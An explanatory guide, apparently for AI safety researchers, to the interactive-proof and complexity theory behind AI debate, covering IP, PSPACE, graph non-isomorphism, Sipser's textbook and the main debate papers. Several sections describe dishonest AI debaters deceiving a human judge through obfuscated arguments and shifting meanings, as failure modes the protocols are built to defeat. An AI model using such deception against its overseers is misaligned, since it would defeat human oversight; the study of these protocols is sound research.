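# Textbooks, lecture notes and courses for learning interactive proofs for AI debate research

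## Interactive proofs and debate: the basic ideas

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker party that some claim is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the idea its standard form, and a first version of the paper appeared in 1985. Interactive proofs have since become central to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have used this theory to analyse debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Few machine learning researchers have studied interactive proofs, so newcomers to debate usually have to learn the subject from textbooks, lecture notes or the debate papers themselves.

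### From written proofs to conversations

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions about an input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists use this as a rough definition of "feasible". The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have written proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a Boolean formula, which combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", can be made true by some setting of its variables. Such a setting is itself a proof, since anyone can substitute the values and check. Finding one may be very hard (a hundred variables have 2^100 possible settings), but only the person writing the proof has to do that.

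NP already has the two roles used throughout the theory, a prover and a verifier. The prover is powerful but untrusted, and tries to convince the verifier of a claim. The verifier, which is trusted but has limited computing power, accepts or rejects the claim. In NP, the prover sends the verifier one message.

Now suppose the claim is that *no* setting makes the formula true. Trying every setting takes exponential time, and no known type of short written proof works for all such formulas. Could a prover do better by answering questions?

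Interaction adds no power over a written proof when the verifier follows fixed rules, because the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the entire conversation. The verifier can then check this transcript line by line like an ordinary proof, so the problem is already in NP. The draft textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* states this as its first theorem.

Randomness can save a verifier time even without interaction. Kalai (2023), in the opening lecture of an MIT course, gives the example of checking that a matrix C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The best known algorithms for multiplying A and B need noticeably more than n^2 steps. But a verifier can pick a random vector x, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times x in about n^2 steps. If C is wrong, the two results differ for almost every x. Nobody knows, however, whether a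 verifier who uses randomness and receives a single written proof can check anything beyond NP.

The gain comes from using both together. In an example from the same draft chapter, Marla claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, choosing at random which goes on the left, and asks her which is which. He does this fifty times. If she is right every time, Arthur is convinced, because someone who tastes no difference would guess correctly fifty times in a row with probability 2^-50. He doesn't need an explanation from Marla or the ability to taste the difference himself.

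An interactive proof, formally, is a protocol in which a randomised polynomial-time verifier questions a prover, subject to two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets it accepted with high probability, conventionally at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets it accepted except with small probability, conventionally at most 1/3.

IP is the class of problems with such a protocol. Thaler stresses in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* that soundness must hold against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that is trying to trick the verifier. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know how the prover works. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

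The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary. The verifier can run the protocol many times with fresh coins and take the majority outcome, which makes the chance of a wrong verdict shrink exponentially. By a standard bound on independent trials, 250 runs bring it below one in a million. But if the verifier must never accept a false claim, interaction adds no power beyond NP, because any accepting transcript, together with the coin tosses behind it, is then a written proof.

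### One protocol in full: graph non-isomorphism

The classic example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. A claim that two graphs are isomorphic belongs to NP, because the relabelling itself is the proof. The obvious way to check that they are not isomorphic is to try all n! relabellings of n vertices. In 2016 Babai found a much faster algorithm, but it still takes slightly more than polynomial time. Bun (2023) notes in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* that nobody has yet placed non-isomorphism in NP.

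Both parties see two graphs, G0 and G1, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph from which H came.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the answer matches its coin.

Suppose first that the claim is true. Let G0 be a star on four vertices, with vertex 1 joined to the other three, and let G1 be the path 1–2–3–4. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many neighbours each vertex has, so H has a vertex with three neighbours if it came from the star and no such vertex if it came from the path. The prover can therefore answer correctly every time. On large graphs the difference may be much harder to find, but the definition allows the prover unlimited computing power. So completeness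 holds with probability 1.

Now suppose the claim is false. Let G0 be the path 1–2–3–4 and G1 the path 2–4–1–3, which is the same graph under other labels. There are 24 ways to shuffle four labels. Applying them to either graph produces the same 12 labelled paths, each from exactly two shuffles. Any particular H therefore has probability 1/12 whichever graph the coin chose, so H carries no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power answers correctly with probability only 1/2. The same argument works for any pair of isomorphic graphs.

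A cheating prover thus has an even chance of passing one round, which is too high. But the verifier can play twenty rounds, each with a fresh coin flip and a fresh shuffle, and accept only if all twenty answers are right. Because the coin flips are independent, the chances multiply, and a cheating prover passes all twenty rounds with probability 2^-20, or 1 in 1,048,576. An honest prover still passes every round, so the verifier doesn't need a majority vote and can reject after a single wrong answer.

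The verifier's coin has to stay secret in this protocol, because a prover who saw it could read off the answer. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that any protocol with secret coins can be replaced by one, sometimes very different, in which the prover sees every toss. The replacement uses two extra messages.

### The classes of problems

Debate papers measure a protocol by the hardest class of problems on which it lets a limited judge reach the right answer. Five classes come up often.

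P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve on its own in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a number is prime. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard the conjecture that P is strictly smaller than NP as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

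An NP question has the form "is there a proof x that passes the check?" The polynomial hierarchy adds further levels by alternating "there is" with "for all", with a fixed number of alternations at each level. A second-level question has the form "is there an x such that for all y the check passes?" An example is whether *there is* a formula of at most fifty symbols that agrees with a given formula *for all* settings of the variables.

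PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially in the size of the input, however long that takes. It corresponds to letting the number of alternations grow with the input. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns, which means deciding whether there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins. A program can do this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next, though it may take exponential time. The pure form of the problem is TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is true when each of its variables is quantified by "there is" or "for all". TQBF is complete for PSPACE, meaning that any other PSPACE problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. The problems that have interactive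 proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP. It contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, so a solution may be exponentially long. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map of 2^n countries so that no two neighbours match. The map is too large to list, so it is given as a short program that computes whether two given countries share a border. (The borders need not be drawable on paper.) A solution assigns a colour to each of the 2^n countries, so just reading it takes exponential time.

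Each class in this list contains the one before it. Theorists believe that P, NP, the hierarchy and PSPACE all differ, but no one has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. Claims that debate goes beyond what a judge could check alone depend on that belief.

### Oracles and human judgement

An oracle is a black box that answers queries in one step. An algorithm with an oracle can submit a question and use the reply, but it cannot see how the oracle produced it. For example, Goldreich and colleagues observe that the prover in the graph protocol does not need unlimited power, because a polynomial-time machine could play the part if it had an oracle that decides whether two graphs are isomorphic.

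Debate papers use oracles to model human judgement. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an algorithm stands for a plan or set of instructions in natural language, and a query to the oracle stands for asking a person one particular question. Oracles suit this purpose because a protocol can query human judgement even though nobody can write it out as a formula. The number of queries is also a natural measure of how much human time a protocol uses, and a good protocol should make few because human time is expensive. One drawback is that some theorems hold only when no oracle is present. Theorems that still hold when one is added are said to relativise.

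### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater benefits from exposing the other's errors. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything else about Alaska and Bali. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

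Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory because a weak verifier checking a strong prover resembles a human overseeing a stronger AI system. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a whole social science research project, making many small decisions along the way. Even an expert would struggle to evaluate the result directly. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, and explicitly called this an analogy. One debater looks for a statement that makes the algorithm output yes, and the other looks for a reply that makes it output no. These moves follow the "there is, for all" pattern of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the debate can lengthen with the question, it can decide problems up to PSPACE.

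In the formal model, two provers compete in a zero-sum game before one verifier, which slightly changes what completeness and soundness mean. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, completeness means that the debater defending a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that the opponent can almost always defeat a false claim, whatever its defender does. The second prover does much of the job of catching the liar that the verifier's coin flips did in the graph protocol, so the guarantee depends on an opponent that is both able and trained to find the flaw. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that most of the theory analyses the game for a judge the debaters already know and leaves out how they would learn to play it.

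Some people start learning this theory with an undergraduate text, usually Sipser's, which Irving and colleagues cite for their main proof. Others prefer a book built around protocols, such as Thaler's, or a graduate text like Arora and Barak's or Goldreich's. University courses often combine these. Bun assigns Arora and Barak at Boston University, and Kalai recommends a survey by Thaler. Some researchers start with the alignment papers and look up definitions as they need them.

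## What the main debate papers expect their readers to know

The right source for a newcomer depends on what the debate papers use. The main theoretical results appeared between 2018 and 2025. Their proofs require less interactive proof theory than their introductions suggest, but the 2025 result also requires a good deal of other mathematics.

### Debate and alternating quantifiers

Irving and colleagues call their polynomial-time judge H. It reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. The paper matches each length of debate to a complexity class and, more loosely, to a way of training machine learning systems:

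| Statements | What the debate decides | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does H say yes to q? | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Is there an x such that H says yes to (q, x)? | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Is there an x such that for all y, H says yes to (q, x, y)? | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | The same with n alternating quantifiers | nth level of the hierarchy | n-round games |
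| Polynomially many | The same with a number of quantifiers that grows with q | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. In a two-sentence proof, Irving and colleagues cite Theorem 8.9 in the 2013 edition of Sipser's textbook, which establishes that TQBF is complete for PSPACE, and use it to rewrite the question as a formula with alternating quantifiers. The debater Alice then chooses values for the "there is" variables, her opponent Bob chooses values for the "for all" variables, and H checks the result.

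A reader therefore needs to know what PSPACE is, how quantifiers alternate and what it means for a problem to be complete for a class. The judge uses no randomness, and the proof uses no theorem about interactive proofs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* traces the model to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternation, which came four years before the first paper on interactive proofs.

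Some background also helps readers fill in what the paper leaves out. Its section heading equates debate with PSPACE, but the theorem covers only one direction, that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. The converse, that every problem debate can decide is in PSPACE, is easy to prove because the memory-saving search that works for Go also works for a debate. Irving and colleagues also write that counting problems form a strictly smaller class than PSPACE, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

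Their own example of a counting problem is a debate about how many primes there are below some large number. It is easiest to follow with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges that claim.
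2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the claim about 12 to 15, where 13 is the only prime.
3. Alice claims that 12 and 13 include one prime, and that 14 and 15 include another. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob challenges the claim about 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Apart from that one test, the judge only had to check that Alice's numbers added up at each step. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 bits takes 1,000 rounds.

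Bob's task is much harder than the judge's. To challenge the right half every time, he has to know how many primes each half contains. The best known algorithm for exactly counting the primes of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Theorem 1 avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

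### Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments

*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

Ambiguity was one of the main obstacles. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level changes when the ice melts. A dishonest debater could talk about "the density of the ice" and later include or exclude the bubble, depending on which helped its argument. Cross-examination makes it harder to switch meanings like this. The rules call for a copy of each debater as it was when it made a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant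 and quote the reply to the judge. The copy hasn't seen how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning would help its side.

Barnes and colleagues state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and link to a separate proof. Colouring a map of 2^n countries with three colours gives some idea of why it helps to question separate copies of a debater. Suppose Alice claims that a valid colouring exists. It is too long to write down, but Bob can name two neighbouring countries, and the judge can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of the first and another copy for the colour of the second. If Alice has a valid colouring, the two replies always differ. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed rule the copies follow must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and Bob can name that pair. A single Alice who heard both questions could make up two different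 colours.

Here again Bob may have to search through exponentially many pairs. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* (2020) that the PSPACE and NEXP results both assume unlimited computing power, and report that this assumption caused serious trouble in their experiments. Dishonest debaters could often construct an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that such an argument reaches a false conclusion, but neither can find the wrong step.

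Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have factored. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it is. It picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but has no idea which. If it could reliably choose the right side each time the range was divided, it could factor the number.

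This debate is like the prime-counting one, except that Bob no longer knows where the flaw is. If he guesses, he has to guess right in every round. If an argument with one flawed step is split in two twenty times, it has 1,048,576 final steps, and a random path reaches the flawed one with a probability of about one in a million. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, insisting that it must have an error somewhere.

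Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by the physics questions, because they believed they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, with many steps that all had to be right, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the correct verdict.

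In complexity terms, they conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust the outcome only for questions in MA. MA is the randomised version of NP, in which the prover sends one written proof and the verifier may toss coins while checking it. MA is far below NEXP, and a reader who doesn't know the two classes will miss how large a concession this is.

In the posts, Barnes and Christiano also score debaters with a proper scoring rule, an idea from statistics. Under such a rule, a debater does best on average by stating the probability it believes. Training debaters to win as often as possible would instead reward overconfidence. For example, if an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and its opponent says 99.99%, the opponent will look more accurate 98% of the time.

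### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than either debater.

They start from a procedure that would take T steps, some of which need human judgement. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, where one step is to decide whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw. An oracle stands for human judgement, and both the debaters and the judge can query it, on the grounds that a trained model can predict many human answers. Only the judge's queries take up anyone's time.

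The paper has three main protocols. In the table, O(T) means at most some constant times T once T is large, S is the amount of memory the procedure uses, l is the length of a query, and K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in human judgement.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent human answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
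| Consistent answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The protocol in the first row works by halving, like the prime-counting debate. Alice states what the procedure's memory should contain halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. A procedure of a million steps takes about twenty rounds, and then the judge checks the remaining step, making at most one query. Bob can find the faulty half by running the procedure from the memory contents Alice has stated, so his total work stays roughly proportional to T.

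Cross-examination makes the protocol shorter still. Alice writes down every step of the computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge reads only the parts of the record that bear on that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob finds it by doing the computation himself. The proofs of both theorems fit on about a page and require little more than knowing how a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves from one step to the next.

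The third protocol allows for people who disagree, or who answer differently on different days. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at a given step. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines which answer goes into the record. Neither can rig the result as long as the other chooses at random. Bob may stop the debate at any step to dispute Alice's probability, and the judge then puts the question to human raters. For example, if Alice said 3/4 of people would see a flaw in a study, she wins when the share of raters who see one is close enough to 3/4.

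Small errors in the human oracle's probabilities of answering "yes" can add up over many steps, and K limits their total effect. If each of these probabilities shifts by at most ε, the procedure's probability of outputting "yes" shifts by at most Kε. K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T.

Newcomers should learn early that, even then, a constant number of queries can be very large, because O(1) only means that the number does not grow with T. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol tests whether Alice's probability is within 1/600 of the raters' answers, and the formula for the sample size gives about 20 million ratings. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this, and a version of the proof that the team checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, uses different constants.

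The proof for varying answers is the longest in the paper. It uses the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that the average of many independent trials is far from its expected value. It then works backwards from the last step of the debate, replacing the human oracle's probabilities with Alice's one at a time and showing that the final answer hardly changes. A reader comfortable with probability and induction can follow it. In two further theorems, Alice proposes the solution as well as defending it, which extends the protocols to versions of NP and MA with an oracle.

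The introduction cites IP = PSPACE, the PCP theorem (which lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three random bits) and work on delegating computation to untrusted servers, but no proof in the paper uses any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false once computations may consult an oracle. The work on delegation does shape their definition, and they compare debate with it. In the best known single-prover protocol for such computations, the verifier's time grows with S², whereas in debate it grows only with S.

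However, to be efficient and avoid obfuscated arguments, these protocols require Alice to write, or at least be able to reconstruct, the complete argument in steps that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation explaining how and why every part of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to debates that split a claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. A footnote in the July 2026 version reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, so readers should check which version they have.

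The debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses.
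4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice tries the RSA-2048 trick. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably doesn't contain it. Bob's estimate for that range is off by only ten percentage points, and by about one after another round. Alice therefore gains very little. To gain more, she would have to know where the flaw in her argument was.

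Bob can do something similar to an honest argument. If a conclusion depends on a hundred steps and he gives each an independent 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. Alice may know that all hundred steps are correct and still be unable to show that any one of his estimates is far off. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

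For example, suppose an argument has nine true subclaims and Bob's probability for each is off by 1%. If the conclusion needs all nine to be true, his estimate for the conclusion can be off by as much as 9%, so ρ is 9. If it needs only a majority, it fails only when at least five are false at once, so the largest possible error is 1.8% and ρ is 1.8. Arguments that gather evidence from many independent sources can therefore have a small ρ, while long chains of deduction have a large one. The paper suggests that debaters might handle mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

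The main theorem has two parts. In the form that the appendix proves, with d rounds of splitting:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy that Alice adopts, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to the fraction of questions she answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Bob can shrink the error by computing more.

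Soundness does not depend on stability, so an honest Alice may lose the debate because her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice. With three rounds, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of about 0.095 per debate if ρ is 1.8, but only 0.00015 if ρ is 9. An Alice who is right half the time gets at most half as much, plus the error. Training has to detect the difference between these payoffs, so it needs far more debates when ρ is large.

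The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, not for each question. Although the paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, the bound in the appendix includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For nine subclaims, that factor is about 134 million. The guarantee still doesn't cover long arguments in which every step has to be right, which Barnes and Christiano could not tell apart from obfuscated ones.

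The completeness proof is mostly a matter of carefully tracking rewards, but the soundness proof uses tools that a book on interactive proofs is unlikely to cover. It has to show that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, a property close to what Dwork and colleagues named outcome indistinguishability in 2021. The construction starts by giving equal probability to every combination of answers to the q subclaims. If some simple test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the construction adjusts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates and looks for another such test.

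Each adjustment is a step of online gradient descent, a machine learning method for making a series of decisions when the loss from each becomes known only after it is made. A standard theorem limits how much worse these decisions can do on average than the best fixed choice, and the proof uses this limit to show that the adjustments soon stop. Nobody could run the construction in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step, so the proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists and that a fairly small circuit can compute it.

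Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the right notion of equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob then responds as well as he can. The appendix also shows that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the analysis of Boolean functions. For online gradient descent, the paper cites Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, which will help with the soundness proof more than any chapter on IP = PSPACE.

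### Neural interactive proofs

The vocabulary of interactive proofs is most directly useful for reading *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which studies how a verifier can learn to question one or more provers when all the parties are neural networks. Its framework generalises the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Hammond and Adam-Day compare existing protocols with several new ones and test them on a small graph isomorphism problem and on a task in which language models check code. Someone who has worked through the graph non-isomorphism protocol already knows the setting of the graph experiment.

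### Which concepts each paper uses

In the table, "proof" marks a concept the reader needs to follow a proof, "statement" marks one needed only to understand the claims, and "motivation" marks one the paper cites as background or for comparison. A dash means the results described above don't use the concept. The 2020 posts have no "proof" entries because the argument for NEXP is in a separate document. The entries for Hammond and Adam-Day cover only the concepts they use to frame their problem.

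| Concept | Irving and colleagues | Barnes and colleagues; Barnes and Christiano | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Hammond and Adam-Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and NP | proof | statement | statement | statement | – |
| Alternating quantifiers | proof | – | – | – | – |
| PSPACE and TQBF | proof | statement (PSPACE only) | motivation | – | – |
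| NEXP | – | statement | motivation | – | – |
| MA | – | statement | statement | – | – |
| Turing machines and records of their steps | – | – | proof | statement | – |
| Oracles | – | – | proof | statement | – |
| Completeness and soundness | – | – | statement | statement | – |
| Interactive proofs with one prover | – | – | motivation | motivation | statement |
| IP = PSPACE | – | – | motivation | – | – |
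| PCP theorem | – | – | motivation | – | – |
| Delegation of computation | – | – | motivation | motivation | – |
| Chernoff bound | – | – | proof | – | – |
| Sensitivity to small changes in probability | – | – | proof | proof | – |
| Proper scoring rules | – | statement | – | – | – |
| Optimal play and equilibria | statement | – | motivation | proof | statement |
| Circuit size | – | – | – | proof | – |
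| Outcome indistinguishability | – | – | – | proof | – |
| Online gradient descent | – | – | – | proof | – |

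## Starting with undergraduate complexity theory: Sipser's textbook

The best reason to start with Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* (2013) is that Theorem 1 in Irving and colleagues' paper relies on the book's Theorem 8.9, a more direct link to the paper than any other textbook has. A few pages after that theorem, Sipser presents the result as a game between two players, which is very close to a debate.

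Sipser wrote the book for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students, and tried to accommodate readers with little experience of proving theorems. He describes algorithms in prose and puts a "proof idea" before many of the proofs. *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* (2021), a guide for people without a formal computer science background, recommends the proof ideas because they supply the comments a lecturer would make. They should suit machine learning researchers who can program but have never translated one problem into another to compare their difficulty.

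### Why TQBF is complete for PSPACE

Theorem 8.9 makes two claims: that TQBF is in PSPACE, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other PSPACE problem into it.

For the first claim, Sipser gives a short recursive algorithm. It sets the first variable to 0 and checks whether the rest of the formula is true, then does the same with 1. If the variable's quantifier is "there is", the formula is true when at least one result is true. If it is "for all", both must be true. With 100 variables the algorithm may try 2^100 settings, but besides the formula it stores little more than the current value of each variable.

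The second claim is harder. Suppose a Turing machine solves some problem with a limited amount of memory. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine, consisting of the contents of its memory cells, the position of its read-write head, and its internal state. A machine with 10 states and 20 cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 10 × 20 × 2^20 configurations, or about 210 million. If it returned to an earlier configuration, it would loop forever, so it has to finish within about 210 million steps. The machine therefore accepts an input exactly when it can get from its starting configuration to an accepting one within that many steps.

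Sipser writes this as a formula, here called R(a, b, t), that is true exactly when the machine can get from configuration a to configuration b in at most t steps.

1. When t is 1, the formula has to check that b is the same as a or follows from it in one step. A single step affects only cells close to the head, so the formula can compare the two configurations three neighbouring cells at a time. The technique comes from the Cook–Levin theorem, which establishes that satisfiability is complete for NP.
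2. For larger t, the obvious formula is "there is a configuration m such that R(a, m, t/2) and R(m, b, t/2)". This is correct, but it contains two copies of R, each of which contains two more. Getting from 210 million steps down to one takes 28 halvings, so the full formula would contain 2^28 copies of the one-step check, about 268 million.
3. Sipser's solution is to write "there is an m such that for all pairs (c, d) among (a, m) and (m, b), R(c, d, t/2)". The "for all" covers both halves of the computation with a single copy of R.

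Each halving now adds only the variables for m, c and d, and a check that (c, d) is one of the two permitted pairs. The full formula has 28 of these layers around a single one-step check. In general, if the machine uses f memory cells, the number of halvings and the length of each layer are both proportional to f, so the length of the formula grows with f², which is polynomial whenever f is.

The formula can also be read as a debate in which Alice chooses m and Bob chooses the pair. For example, suppose a simple machine's memory is a three-bit counter that goes up by one at each step. Alice claims that the machine gets from 000 to 101 within four steps, but it needs five.

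1. Alice names 010 as the midpoint. The counter does get from 000 to 010 in two steps, so Bob challenges the claim that it gets from 010 to 101 in two.
2. Alice names 011. Bob challenges the claim that the counter gets from 011 to 101 in one step.
3. The judge adds one to 011, gets 100 and rejects Alice's claim.

Irving and colleagues describe this protocol as a way to debate a simulation with exponentially many steps and note that it works only if the simulation is deterministic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first protocol also works by halving, so Theorem 8.9 is good preparation for their paper too.

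### The formula game

Sipser turns any fully quantified formula into a game between Player E and Player A, named after the symbols ∃ and ∀. Player E chooses values for the "there is" variables and Player A for the "for all" variables, in the order the quantifiers appear. Player E wins if the formula is true once every variable has a value. Sipser's Player A therefore corresponds to Bob, not Alice.

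His first example is "there is x, for all y, there is z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)". Alice starts with x = 1, which makes the first bracket true. After Bob chooses y, she gives z the opposite value. One of y and z is then 1, which makes the second bracket true, and the other is 0, which makes the third true. Alice therefore has a winning strategy, meaning a reply to everything Bob might do, and this is equivalent to the formula being true.

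The order of moves matters. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could set y equal to z, which would make the second bracket false if both were 0 and the third false if both were 1.

The formula game becomes the debate in Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1 when a judge translates the question into a formula at the start and checks the chosen values at the end. With 100 variables, the game could go 2^100 ways, but the judge looks at only one. Irving and colleagues write their formula with strictly alternating quantifiers. Adding dummy variables that appear nowhere else in the formula converts any other pattern to this one.

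One play is good evidence only if both sides play well. Sipser changes the last bracket of his example to "(y or not z)", which makes the formula false. Bob can win by choosing y = 0, because the second bracket then requires z to be 1 and the third requires it to be 0. But if he chooses y = 1, all three brackets are true and Alice wins with a false claim. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can play every such game perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover debaters who cannot find their best moves, the problem Barnes and Christiano ran into with obfuscated arguments.

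Sipser then applies the formula game to geography, a children's game in which players take turns naming cities, each beginning with the last letter of the one before. He generalises it to allow any rule for which word may follow which, and proves that deciding who can win is PSPACE-complete. One part of the proof suggests a way to save the judge work. After the players have chosen all the values, Bob names one bracket that he says is false, and Alice has to name a true item in it. In the first example, with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, Bob might name "(not y or not z)" and Alice would answer "not z". The judge would only have to check that z is 0, even if the formula had a million brackets. This requires the formula to be a series of "or" brackets joined by "and", and one of Sipser's problems is to show that TQBF remains PSPACE-complete under that restriction.

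### Alternation as a model of debate

Section 10.3 of the book covers alternation, the theory behind debate's formal model. An ordinary nondeterministic machine can split into several branches, and it accepts if any branch accepts. An alternating machine also has a second kind of split, where every branch must accept. "Any" splits correspond to Alice's moves and "all" splits to Bob's.

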